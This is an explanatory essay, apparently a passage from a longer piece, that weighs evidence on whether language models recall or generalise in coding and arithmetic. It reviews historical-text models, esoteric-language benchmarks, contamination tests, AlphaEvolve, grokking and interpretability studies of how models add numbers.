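The known leaks probably matter little for programming. A modern introduction to a reprinted book might well mention Roosevelt, but it is very unlikely to explain Python. A misdated programming manual could do more damage, but it would contain so much modern vocabulary that the filter should have caught it. Traces of computing are more likely to come from digitisation. Luo and colleagues removed web addresses and fragments of HTML, the markup language of web pages, from their own corpus, and they mention an earlier model that produced the phrase "Digitized by Google". Such scraps might slightly improve a model's handling of computer notation, but a model couldn't learn from them what a Python function does.

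talkie's weak results also count against a large leak, since a model that had read many programs should have managed more than one-line answers. A small leak is harder to exclude, and the easiest problems are exactly where it would help. Levine and colleagues could search their corpus for typical Python phrases. Outsiders couldn't do so in late May 2026, when the talkie page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, offered three models but no public dataset. Anyone could still ask the base model for a Python function without giving it any examples. If it wrote working code, that would be a clear sign of a leak.

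This check wouldn't work as well on the version of talkie that people can chat with. Levine and colleagues trained that version further, first with one modern Claude model grading its answers and then on conversations between talkie and another modern Claude model. They admit that this training shapes its behaviour anachronistically, and an earlier, smaller version wrote in listicles after it.

Another way to check for leaks is to repeat the test on models whose makers collected their text separately, since the same stray document is less likely to be in all of them. Quite a few such models now exist. Luo and colleagues trained TypewriterLM on extensively filtered text from 1700 to 1913 and compared it with several others. The table gives the models' scores on ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice school science questions where guessing scores about 25%.

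| Model | Latest training text | Parameters (billions) | ARC-Easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimeCapsuleLLM-v2 | 1875 | 1.22 | 30.3% |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 1899 | 0.34 | 33.9% |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.29 | 36.7% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.24 | 43.3% |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 | 55.8% |
| GPT-2 XL | 2019 | 1.55 | 50.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 | 77.4% |

The other historical models are all smaller than talkie and do worse on these questions, so most would probably fail the Python test whether or not their training text was clean. TypewriterLM looks like the best candidate. Luo and colleagues also mention Ranke-4B, a family of models with cutoffs between 1913 and 1946. If its members are strong enough to solve any of the problems, they could help show whether leaked text explains the Python answers, because models with later cutoffs might then do better as more modern material leaked into their training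 text. Hobbyists are building historical models too. *Making a vintage LLM from scratch* (Constantin, 2026) describes training one with 340 million parameters and a cutoff of 1900, mostly on rented processors.

A larger talkie would be more informative than a smaller rival, because it is still unclear whether the slow gains lead to anything beyond small edits. In April 2026 Levine and colleagues said they were training a model at the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, and hoped to release it that summer. In mid-September their page still listed it as planned. They also estimated that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT.

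### Training both models to fix software

A handful of examples in a prompt is very little to learn a programming language from. Ricardo Olmedo (ricdomolm), a researcher at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, reports in *talkie-1930-coder* that the 1930 model can do more after fine-tuning on 100,000 examples of software repair. Each example is a step-by-step record, called a trajectory, of an AI agent working on a programming task. The trajectories came from SWE-smith, a collection of such tasks and records. The model card for *talkie-web-coder* describes the same training for the web-trained twin.

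ricdomolm then tested both on 446 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark (with flaws of its own) built from real problems that people had reported in Python projects. The model has to find the relevant code in the project and change it so that the project's tests pass. This is much harder than writing a short function, and here the model gets only one attempt at each task per run.

| Starting model | Tasks solved in each run (of 446) | Average | Standard deviation between runs |
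|---|---|---|---|
| talkie, text before 1931 | 23, 18, 20, 23, 16 | 4.48% | 0.69 points |
| Twin, web text | 31, 23, 23 | 5.75% | 1.04 points |

The web model solved 5.7 more tasks on average, but most of that lead comes from its one run with 31. It solved 23 in each of the other two, matching the 1930 model's best two runs. The standard error of the difference is about 3 tasks, and with so few runs the 95% confidence interval ranges from roughly 4 tasks in favour of the 1930 model to 15 in favour of the web model. That interval covers only the variation between test runs. ricdomolm lists one fine-tuned version of each model, and repeating the fine-tuning could shift either score.

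So the scores are compatible with no difference between the models, but also with the web model solving three-quarters more tasks than the 1930 model. A gap of 1.3 percentage points looks small partly because both scores are close to zero.

The talkie pair's scores are low even for small models. In *mini-coder*, Olmedo (2025) trained two models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 400,000 trajectories, and they scored 18.6% and 26.8% on SWE-bench Verified. Qwen 3 4B Instruct, an ordinary chat model, scored 4.0%. These figures aren't strictly comparable with the talkie pair's, because the number of trajectories and the set of tasks differ. Still, the web-trained model has 13 billion parameters and scored only 5.75%, so either it gained little useful programming knowledge from pretraining or the fine-tuning failed to bring out what it had learned.

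That makes the small gap hard to interpret. The twin was pretrained on general web pages, not a large collection of programs, so the comparison is between no code and a modest amount of it. It doesn't establish that code in pretraining hardly matters once a model gets enough fine-tuning. Both models may also have solved mainly the easiest tasks, where knowing the format and making one obvious edit would be enough. In that case, the gap could be small even if the models differed greatly in programming ability, because neither would solve enough of the harder tasks to show the difference.

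Both models may also handle long texts poorly. Wang, in *talkie-1930-13b-base-hf*, gives talkie's context window, the amount of text it can process at once, as 2,048 tokens, but ricdomolm fine-tuned both models on sequences of up to 65,536 tokens. If neither learned to handle such long sequences properly, both would fail many tasks for reasons unrelated to Python.

The 4.48% score shows that a model can learn to repair some real software even if its pretraining text contained practically no code. A model that had learned nothing useful would have solved almost no tasks, because a random change to a large project almost never fixes a specific fault. But the 1930 model had studied 100,000 worked examples by then, so this was no longer a test of writing Python without having read any. Its successes could come from general methods of repair or from the tasks' resemblance to particular examples,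 and ricdomolm's scores don't show which.

They also can't show how much the old books contributed. It would help to train a third model with the same architecture on the same trajectories, starting from random weights. If it also solved about 20 tasks, the trajectories alone would explain the 1930 model's score. If it solved none, training on text from before 1931 had in some way prepared the 1930 model to learn programming. Training all three models on 1,000 and 10,000 trajectories as well would show whether the web model needs fewer examples to reach the same level, which is the benefit one would most expect from earlier training on code.

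## Coding in unfamiliar languages and solving new problems

Unlike the model trained on pre-1931 text, leading commercial models were trained on so much Python that it is hard to find an ordinary programming task without a close precedent in their training data. One way around this is to test them on ordinary tasks in an unfamiliar programming language.

*EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) did this with 80 short problems, ranging from adding two integers to finding the longest increasing run of values hidden in a list. Models had to solve each one in five esoteric languages, which programmers invented as puzzles or jokes and which hardly anyone uses. Brainfuck has only eight commands, each a single character. A Befunge-98 program is a grid of characters that the computer can read in any direction. In Whitespace, only spaces, tabs and line breaks count. Unlambda builds everything by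 combining functions, and Shakespeare programs look like plays. All five can express any computation that Python can, but models have far less code in them to learn from. On GitHub, a site for sharing code, Sharma and Chopra counted 684,596 projects tagged Python, 2,028 tagged Brainfuck and 11 tagged Shakespeare.

Each prompt contained the language's documentation and a description of the problem. A program counted as correct only if it produced exactly the expected output on six tests the model couldn't see. Sharma and Chopra tested five models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with five prompting methods. The simplest method asked for a program straight away. Others let the model revise its program up to five times after seeing what happened when it ran.

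The best models solved all 80 problems in Python and JavaScript. In the esoteric languages, the highest score was GPT-5.4's 11.2% (nine problems) in Befunge-98, with access to the results of its runs. No model solved anything beyond the easiest of four difficulty levels, and none solved any problems in Whitespace. Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised the average score by less than one percentage point.

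Sharma and Chopra conclude that the models lack familiarity with the languages and that better prompting can't make up for it. They have also drawn stronger conclusions. In the abstract of one version of *EsoLang-Bench*, they write that high scores on ordinary coding tests increasingly reflect memorisation rather than reasoning. In another version, they write that in-context learning "primarily activates training priors", meaning that examples in a prompt mostly bring out what a model already knows.

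### Rare languages or difficult ones?

These languages are rare, and their inventors also made them difficult on purpose. Brainfuck has no variables, and each memory cell holds a number from 0 to 255. To add 480 and 75, a program has to read the digits one character at a time, convert them to numbers, carry between cells and convert the result back. A person who knew Python well and had just read the Brainfuck manual would probably fail most of the 80 problems too, but that wouldn't show that they had merely memorised Python.

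Sharma and Chopra reply that difficulty alone can't explain the collapse, because models do well on much harder problems, such as those of the International Mathematical Olympiad. But a model could be good at finding the clever ideas that olympiad problems require and still be bad at keeping track of thousands of symbols without a mistake, which is what makes Brainfuck hard.

Sharma and Chopra's own counts also fit the scarcity explanation poorly. GitHub has more projects tagged Whitespace (125) than Befunge-98 (86), and over twenty times as many tagged Brainfuck as Befunge-98. Yet the models did best in Befunge-98 and got nothing right in Whitespace. They acknowledge that identifying the cause would take a controlled experiment in which models are given varying amounts of an invented language whose syntax is no more complex than the comparison language's.

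Models do better in less difficult languages. Wang, Amjith and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning for Esoteric Programming Languages*, found that models given documentation and a few examples could write some correct code in four other rare languages, though far less than in common ones. Sharma and Chopra found that examples raised accuracy in Pyth, a very terse relative of Python, from 16.7% to 30.8%, and they attribute the gain to Pyth's similarity to Python. If they are right, the models were applying familiar patterns to a new language, but only to a closely related one.

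### Writing a program that writes the program

A follow-up by the same group, *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026), produced considerably different results. Sharma and colleagues gave the same problems to coding agents, which are models that can edit files, run commands and see the output. Each agent worked through all 80 problems in order and kept its files from one to the next. It could run its programs any number of times but had only three submissions per problem. The study left out Unlambda because it ran too slowly.

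The table compares these results with those from EsoLang-Bench for the two models that appear in both studies. The figures are percentages of the 80 problems.

| Model and setting | Brainfuck | Befunge-98 | Whitespace | Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, best of five prompting methods | 6.2 | 11.2 | 0 | 2.5 |
| GPT-5.4, agent | 98.8 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, agent | 80.0 | 80.0 | 100 | 87.5 |
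| Claude Sonnet 4.6, agent | 15.0 | 80.0 | 100 | 70.0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, agent | 6.3 | 13.8 | 88.8 | 21.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, agent | 5.0 | 5.0 | 81.3 | 7.5 |
| Kimi K2.5, best of five prompting methods | 0 | 2.5 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Kimi K2.5, agent | 5.0 | 6.3 | 31.3 | 2.5 |

The strongest agents often wrote a Python program that output a program in the unfamiliar language, rather than writing that program directly. They used this technique, called metaprogramming, without being told to.

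A small example shows why it helps. Brainfuck's memory is a row of cells with a pointer at one of them. The commands `>` and `<` move the pointer, `+` and `-` change the current cell by one, and `[` and `]` repeat whatever stands between them until the current cell is zero. The following Python program is much simpler than the agents' own, but works the same way. It writes Brainfuck code that puts 5 in cell 3 and 2 in cell 1, then adds cell 1 to cell 3:

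```python
code, here = "", 0          # Brainfuck written so far; pointer position

def go(cell):               # move the pointer to a cell
    global code, here
    code += ">" * (cell - here) + "<" * (here - cell)
    here = cell

def put(cell, n):           # add the number n to a cell
    global code
    go(cell); code += "+" * n

def move(a, b):             # add cell a to cell b, emptying a
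    global code
    go(a); code += "[-"
    go(b); code += "+"
    go(a); code += "]"

put(3, 5); put(1, 2); move(1, 3)
print(code)                 # prints  >>>+++++<<++[->>+<<]
```

Someone writing the last line by hand has to remember where the pointer is after every symbol. With the generator, Python keeps track of the pointer, and the author only has to write `move(1, 3)`. The same functions work for the next problem.

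Claude Opus 4.6 switched to this method on the fourth Brainfuck problem, which asks for the sum of two integers. It first submitted a handwritten program of 1,884 characters, which failed. Opus then wrote a Python generator, which produced a 24,500-character Brainfuck program that passed all six tests. It reused and extended the generator for later problems. For Whitespace, it wrote a generator before attempting the first problem.

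To measure how much generators mattered, Sharma and colleagues repeated the test with generators banned. On Brainfuck, Opus solved 27 problems instead of 64, and GPT-5.4 solved 29 instead of 79. Requiring generators in JavaScript or Rust instead of Python made much less difference (63 and 55 for Opus, 77 and 79 for GPT-5.4). The drop under the ban may exaggerate the value of generators, because the researchers enforced it partly by removing the agents' access to the command line, which is useful for other things.

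### Generalisation or a way around the language?

Metaprogramming lets the agent partly avoid the unfamiliar language. The agent writes a Python program with ordinary named variables and functions, and that program generates the long strings of symbols. GPT-5.4 certainly didn't become as fluent in Brainfuck as it is in Python. If it had, the ban on generators would have made little difference to its results.

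However, a generator works only if its author correctly understands what each Brainfuck command does. If `move` returned to the wrong cell before closing the loop, every program that used it would fail. Knowing Python doesn't provide this understanding, so the agents had to get it from the documentation or from what they already knew about Brainfuck. They then had to build up from moving single cells to handling multi-digit negative numbers.

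It is hard to determine how much of this was recall. The instructions included short snippets for moving, copying and adding cells, so the agents didn't have to invent those. Many of the problems, such as finding a greatest common divisor, are textbook exercises, and their Python solutions will have been in any large model's training data. Generators like these are simple compilers (programs that translate one language into another), and hobbyists have published compilers that produce Brainfuck. Sharma and colleagues don't claim that the languages were absent from the training data.

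An experiment with weaker agents suggests that recalling the idea isn't enough. Sharma and colleagues gave them written advice based on Opus's successful run, including the advice to write a generator. On Brainfuck, Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 12 problems both with and without the advice, and GPT-5.4 mini improved only from 5 to 8. When the researchers added working helper code that contained no solutions, Sonnet solved 64 and GPT-5.4 mini 53, but Claude Haiku 4.5 still solved only 7. The hard part seems to be building functions that work and combining them correctly.

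The strongest agents most plausibly recalled the algorithms and the general idea of a compiler, and generalised when fitting them to the language. The finished generator is a rule in the strict sense, because it translates every new problem in the same way, but it is stored in a Python file rather than in the model's weights.

The results also weaken the conclusions of EsoLang-Bench. Prompted models got nothing right in Whitespace, but it was the easiest language for agents. Its instructions are fairly ordinary once a generator handles the invisible characters. The zero scores therefore mostly measured how hard it is to write those characters directly, and are weak evidence about whether a model can learn what the instructions do.

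### Problems published after the cutoff

Another way to avoid recall is to test a model on new problems in a familiar language. Contest sites date their programming problems, so researchers can compare a model's accuracy on problems published before and after its knowledge cutoff (the date after which no text is meant to be in its training data). If accuracy falls sharply at the cutoff, some of the model's success on older problems was probably recall.

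Lang, Lang and colleagues (2026) ran this test in *Perish or Flourish?*, as part of a study of functional programming, a style in which programs combine functions instead of changing stored values step by step. They collected 721 problems published between 2021 and 2025 on LeetCode, a programming practice site, and gave GPT-4o one attempt at each problem in each of four languages. Around its training cutoff, accuracy in Java dropped from 52.0% to 32.8%. In Scala, a language that mixes functional and ordinary programming, it was 35.8% before the drop and 21.6% after it. Accuracy stayed roughly level in the functional languages OCaml and Haskell.

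The trouble with this kind of test is that newer problems may also be harder. Suppose a model solves 60% of medium problems and 20% of hard ones, whether or not it has seen them before. If three-quarters of the old problems are medium and the rest hard, it solves

$$0.75 \times 60\% + 0.25 \times 20\% = 50\%$$

of them. If only 30% of the new problems are medium, it solves

$$0.3 \times 60\% + 0.7 \times 20\% = 32\%$$

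This is nearly the same fall as in Java, with no recall. Lang and colleagues don't say whether they matched the old and new problems for difficulty, although LeetCode labels every problem easy, medium or hard.

OCaml and Haskell serve as a partial control because GPT-4o had to solve the same problems in those languages. If the newer problems were harder, accuracy should have fallen there too. Recall would explain the observed difference quite well, because LeetCode doesn't offer starting code for OCaml or Haskell, so the web presumably contains many solutions to its problems in Java and few in those two languages. This explanation would also mean that GPT-4o had stored something close to the text of the solutions, since remembering the underlying method should have helped in every language.

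The figures need checking before anyone relies on this argument, though. GPT-4o solved 38.8% of all 721 problems in Scala. Both Scala figures, 35.8% and 21.6%, are lower than that, so they can't be its averages for all problems before and after the cutoff. They probably come from two of the six periods into which Lang and colleagues divided the problems, and small groups of problems give noisy results. The OCaml result is also open to doubt. If GPT-4o's accuracy stayed near its overall 36.2%, it did better in OCaml than in Java on the newer problems, which would be surprising for a language with so little public code.

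The study's other models could provide a better control. GPT-3.5's training text ended before nearly all of these problems appeared, so a fall in its accuracy over the same periods would reflect difficulty alone. GPT-5 has a later cutoff than GPT-4o, so its accuracy should fall later if recall is responsible. Publishing all three models' scores by period would do much to separate recall from difficulty.

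Testing a model on problems published after its training cutoff doesn't fully rule out recall, because a new problem may be an old one in different words.

### Disturbing the prompt

When all the problems in a fixed benchmark are old, their dates can't show whether a model has memorised them. In *Learned or Memorized?*, Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026) make small changes to a problem and observe how abruptly the model's answers get worse. They assume that a model that has memorised an item depends on its exact wording, while one that has learned the underlying pattern can handle changes that a person would ignore.

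They define a model's *memorisation advantage* on a training item as the difference between its performance on that item and on a similar item it hasn't seen. Since they usually don't know which items a model has seen, they estimate it as follows:

1. Start with the original prompt and make versions with progressively stronger changes, up to level 5.
2. Collect three answers from the model at each level and average their scores. Call the average at level $k$ $s_k$.
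3. Take the largest fall between neighbouring levels:

$$\text{sensitivity} = \max_k \, (s_k - s_{k+1})$$

In an invented example, one model scores 0.90, 0.88, 0.35, 0.33, 0.30 and 0.28 on the six versions, and another scores 0.90, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.50 and 0.40. Both do much worse on the last version than on the first, but the first model has a sensitivity of 0.53 and the second only 0.10. The first model's sudden drop between the second and third versions suggests that a small change broke the match with a stored text.

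Djiré and colleagues applied this to eight open models, with 19 sets of test items. Sensitivity varied a lot by task:

| Task or benchmark | Sensitivity |
|---|---|
| Describing what code does (summarisation) | Below 0.3 |
| Writing tests for code | 0.4 to 0.7 |
| Repairing faulty programs, most benchmarks | 0.5 to 0.8 |
| Repairing faulty programs, Defects4J | 0.2 to 0.4 |
| CVEFixes, a collection of security flaws and their fixes | Below 0.1 |

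StarCoder's sensitivity reached 0.8 on some benchmarks, such as APPS, a collection of programming problems known to be in the model's training data. This result supports the method because the score was high where recall was a real possibility.

The low sensitivity scores on Defects4J and CVEFixes are more surprising, because researchers have long suspected that both leaked into training data. Djiré and colleagues take the scores as a sign that models may be generalising from this data. But low sensitivity is evidence of generalisation only where the model did well on the unchanged prompt. A model that already gets an item wrong has little room to get worse, and so does one that guesses "vulnerable" or "safe" regardless of the code.

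High sensitivity is also ambiguous, as Djiré and colleagues point out. The model may have memorised the item, or it may be so poor at the task that any change disrupts its output. Sensitivity is also hard to compare across tasks because their scoring methods differ. For example, a summary can be good in many different wordings, while a repaired program may have to match a reference closely. Measuring sensitivity takes far less compute than measuring counterfactual memorisation because it needs no retraining, but it is much less direct. It seems most useful for comparing models on the same benchmark, where the task and scoring are fixed.

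### Running a program known only from its source

These tests all start from benchmarks that a model may have seen. In *Programming by Backprop*, Cook, Sapora and colleagues (2025) controlled exposure directly, testing whether a model can carry out a program after training only on its source code. Treutlein and colleagues set the reverse task, in which models saw a function's inputs and outputs and had to work out its code.

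Cook and colleagues fine-tuned models on two groups of short programs for simple mathematical problems and algorithms. The training data contained the source code for both groups, but examples of inputs with their outputs for only the first. They then gave the models inputs for programs in the second group and asked for the outputs.

In an invented example, the training data might define a function `blorf(x)` that returns `3 * x + 2` but never show it in use. The test then asks for `blorf(7)` without repeating the definition. No document states the answer, 23, so a model has to recall the definition from the name and apply it to 7. The first group of programs can teach the model how code relates to its results in general, but not what `blorf` does.

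The models could do this to some extent, and did considerably better after training on code than after training on ordinary-language descriptions of the same procedures. They were also more reliable when they wrote out the steps before answering, though they sometimes produced the right output without doing so.

When a model writes out the steps, it may recall the source code and then work through it as if the code were in the prompt. Even then, it doesn't recall the answer itself. The direct answers are more interesting because the model never writes the code down, so any use it makes of the stored definition must happen inside the network.

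Cook and colleagues also compared training on source code with training on examples whose inputs were as unevenly distributed as they would be in natural text. Training on the code gave more consistent accuracy across inputs, as one would expect if the models were applying a rule. The models had to generalise about how programs behave, but they didn't have to discover a program's rule from examples, because the code already contained it.

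### Algorithms that nobody had published

If a model produces an algorithm better than any that people have found, its training text can't have contained that algorithm. AlphaEvolve, a system that Google DeepMind announced in 2025, searches for such algorithms. In its best-known result, it found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. Sharma and Chopra cite this result as evidence that models can handle extremely hard problems.

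A matrix is a grid of numbers, and the schoolbook method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices takes 64 multiplications. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen showed how to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8. A 4 × 4 matrix can be treated as a 2 × 2 matrix of smaller blocks, so using his method twice takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48, the first improvement in this setting in 56 years.

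*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a language model is only one part. A person supplies a starting program and a second program that automatically scores any attempt. Google's Gemini models propose changes to the code, and the scoring program tests each version. The system keeps a collection of promising versions and includes some of them in later prompts so that the models can build on them. This loop repeats many times.

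Matrix multiplication involved another layer of search. The starting program was a numerical optimiser, which adjusts a large set of numbers until they define a valid way of multiplying matrices. The Gemini models proposed changes to that optimiser, and running the improved version produced the method with 48 multiplications, which could be checked exactly with algebra. So the models contributed ideas for how to look for the new method but didn't write it down themselves.

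Novikov and colleagues found that results got worse when they removed the evolutionary loop and when they used only a smaller language model, so both the loop and the model mattered, but it is hard to divide the credit any further. Because automatic scoring lets the system discard any number of bad proposals, its success shows that it produced some good proposals, but not how often. The same is true of the pre-1931 model, which had a hundred attempts at each problem. Sharma and Chopra's comparison with EsoLang-Bench is uneven because the models they tested had at most a handful of attempts and had to write the unfamiliar code themselves.

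"New" in this work means better than the best published result the researchers knew of. They tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known result on about 75% of them and improved on it in about 20%. The matches are weak evidence against recall, since the models' training data may have included the relevant papers. The improvements are much stronger evidence, because the training data could not have included results that nobody had found yet. The changes that led to them may still have combined well-known optimisation tricks.

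AlphaEvolve's record of 48 multiplications for 4 × 4 matrices stands only among methods that, like Strassen's, can be applied to blocks of a larger matrix. Shmuel Winograd published a method in 1968 that also uses 48 multiplications. But it relies on $ab = ba$, which is true of ordinary numbers but not of matrices, so it can't be applied to blocks.

A later project shows how easily a solved problem can look unsolved. In *Semi-autonomous mathematics discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) ran a Gemini-based system on 700 conjectures listed as open in a database of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to Sharma and Chopra's summary, the system resolved 13 of them. For eight, it found solutions in the literature that were missing from the database. The other five solutions appear to be new, in that nobody has yet found an earlier one.

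## Adding numbers by lookup or by method

Most of the evidence so far has come from models' answers, but researchers can also look inside a network to find out how it computes them. Addition suits this approach because the possible methods are well known, and because right answers alone are almost no evidence of which one a model uses. There are only 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and specifying each result takes under 8 bits. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model could store the whole table in about 21,000 of its billions of parameters.

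### Right answers that come late

The clearest results come from networks far smaller than a language model. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, taught modular arithmetic to transformers with about 400,000 parameters. Modulo 97, numbers wrap round after 96, so 90 + 10 = 3. The network was trained on a random part of the table for one operation, such as addition or division, and then had to fill in the rest. Each number was an arbitrary symbol, so the network couldn't use the digits in "90" and had to learn how each number behaves from the training entries alone.

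In the best-known run, the network trained on half of the division table. Within 1,000 training steps it got nearly all of those entries right, but it did no better than chance on the other half. Its accuracy on that half barely improved until about step 100,000, and came close to 100% only around step 1,000,000. Power and colleagues called this delay grokking. Recall can't explain the correct answers on the second half, because the network never trained on those entries. Analogy is a poor explanation too, since arbitrary symbols don't resemble one another until the network has learned something about how they behave.

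Grokking doesn't always happen. For the operation $x^3 + xy^2 + y$, the networks never generalised, even when trained on 95% of the table. For easier operations, training on a larger share of the table removed the delay, so accuracy on seen and unseen entries rose together. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) induced the delay on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on arithmetic tables. The delay therefore depends on how researchers train a network and isn't limited to arithmetic.

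### A method built from circles

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what a network of this kind had learned. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the addition table modulo 113, or about 3,800 of 12,769 sums. The transformer got the training sums right early on, and the rest after about 10,000 passes over the data.

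The method treats addition as turning a dial. The network represents each number $a$ by the cosine and sine of an angle $wa$, where $w = 2\pi k/113$ for some whole number $k$. It then combines the angles of the two numbers using the standard identities

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$
$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb)$$

Finally, it scores every possible answer $c$ by $\cos(w(a+b-c))$. The right answer scores 1, because $a+b-c$ is then 0 or 113, which makes the angle $w(a+b-c)$ a whole number of turns.

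Take 100 + 50, which is 150, or 37 after wrapping round. With $k = 14$, each unit turns the dial by 14/113 of a circle. This puts 100 at 140.2° (after twelve full turns) and 50 at 70.1°, so

$$\cos(210.3°) = (-0.768)(0.341) - (0.640)(0.940) \approx -0.864$$

The number 37 also lies at 210.3° on this dial, so it gets a score of 1. But one dial isn't enough. The number 45 is eight units further on, and 8 × 14 = 112, so it lies almost a full turn away and scores 0.998. The network solves this by using five dials with different values of $k$ and adding up the scores. If all five count equally, three of the candidates compare like this:

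| Candidate | $k=14$ | $k=35$ | $k=41$ | $k=42$ | $k=52$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37 (right) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| 38 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 45 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |

The network might not use these waves even though they appear in its weights, so Nanda and colleagues removed parts of its output and checked whether the answers got worse. Removing any one of the five frequencies did considerable harm, while removing any other did none. When they removed everything except the five, the prediction penalty fell by 70%, so the parts they removed had mostly been making the network's predictions worse.

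They used the same kind of test to follow the network through training. After the first stage, it always answered the training sums correctly. Early on, these answers stayed good even without the five frequencies, so the network must have been recalling them. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, removing the frequencies harmed these answers more and more. The network was moving from recalling answers to using a rule, but its training accuracy did not show the change. Accuracy on unseen sums jumped only later, while the network was losing what it had memorised.

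Nanda and colleagues attribute this loss to weight decay, which keeps shrinking the weights during training and so favours a solution that needs smaller ones. Their networks never generalised without weight decay or something similar. But weight decay can't be the whole explanation, because Power and colleagues used none in their run on division.

Other networks don't necessarily learn the same method. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier work in which different training settings led to different mechanisms for the same task. But *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the trigonometric method outside language-style networks, in an image generator that had learned to add numbers shown as pictures.

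### How Claude adds 36 and 59

A full language model learns to add from ordinary text. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Its individual neurons are hard to interpret because each takes part in many unrelated tasks, so the researchers trained a substitute that imitates Claude's computation using 30 million "features". Most features are inactive at any moment, and many have a recognisable meaning. The researchers traced which features led to an answer, then tested their findings by changing those features in Claude itself.

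For 36 + 59, researchers found that the model uses two parallel paths. One estimates the size of the sum, with a feature for adding a number near 36 to one near 60 activating a feature for sums near 92. The other finds the last digit, with a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 activating a feature for sums ending in 5. Together, the two paths give 95.

This works without carrying because any ten consecutive numbers include exactly one that ends in 5. If the estimate narrows the sum to between 88 and 97, 95 is the only candidate that ends in 5. The estimate has to be fairly good, though. If it were centred on 89, 85 would be closer than 95, and the answer could be wrong by ten.

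When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. They also traced how it produced 95 in that conversation and found the same features as before. Claude probably learned this explanation from the many texts that teach addition, separately from learning to add. A model's own account is therefore poor evidence of whether it used a rule.

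### The same digits in a list of references

The last-digit feature was also active in texts that contain no written sum. One was a table of astronomical measurements, in which each observation period lasted 38 or 39 minutes. The latest began at minute 6, and the feature was active where Claude had to predict that it would end at minute 45.

A more surprising example was a citation of the journal *Polymer*, volume 36. Volume 1 appeared in 1960 and the number rises by one each year, so volume 36 appeared in 1995 (1959 + 36). Claude predicted this year using several of the same features it used to add 36 and 59. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature for "6 plus 9" with the one for "9 plus 9", Claude's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998.

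The replacement is good evidence that the last digit came from a component that Claude also uses for ordinary sums. If Claude had retrieved "1995" as a stored phrase, changing an addition feature shouldn't have turned the 5 into an 8. Without the replacement, recall would have been a natural explanation, since the training text may well have contained this citation.

Claude can also use the result of an addition without giving it as the answer. In the expression (4 + 5) * 3, the features for 4 + 5 support the answer "9" by default. Other features detect that a multiplication follows, and the 9 then contributes to the correct answer, 27.

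### Heuristics or helices?

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied individual neurons and found a less orderly mechanism. They tested four open models, including GPT-J and two versions of Llama 3, on all four basic operations. In the middle and late layers, about 200 neurons per layer were enough to reproduce most of the models' performance on one operation. In Llama3-8B, they matched 91% of these neurons to simple patterns, such as "the first number is even" or "the result lies between 150 and 180".

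Nikankin and colleagues call each such pattern a heuristic. For 226 − 68, both of those patterns apply, and each neuron adds a little support for suitable answers. The correct answer, 158, gets the most support overall, though no single neuron identifies it. They conclude that the models rely on a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or memorised sums.

To test this, they switched off all the neurons for one heuristic at a time. Accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 points on problems that fitted the heuristic, and by less on other problems. The models still got most answers right because other heuristics supported them. Accuracy fell much further when they switched off neurons from several heuristics that applied to the same problem. Switching off the same number of neurons from heuristics that didn't apply reduced it much less.

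Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, describe a more unified method, even though two of their three models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, were also in Nikankin and colleagues' study. They found that these models represent a number $a$ approximately as a combination of

$$a, \quad \cos\!\left(\tfrac{2\pi a}{T}\right), \quad \sin\!\left(\tfrac{2\pi a}{T}\right) \qquad \text{for } T = 2, 5, 10, 100$$

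With one value of $T$, this describes a helix, a curve that circles while moving steadily along a line. Each $T$ acts as a dial that completes one turn every $T$ numbers. On the dial with $T = 10$, 36 lies at 0.6 of a turn and 59 at 0.9. Together they make 1.5 turns, which points to 5, the last digit of the sum. The line and the dial with $T = 100$ carry information about size.

Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the helix with activation patching. Suppose a model is working on 12 + 59. They replace its internal vector for 12 with one built from the helix formula for 36. If the formula captures what the model uses, the answer should move from 71 towards 95. In GPT-J, the helix vector had 86% of the effect of the model's real vector, compared with 37% for a polynomial with as many terms, each measured at its best layer. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect.

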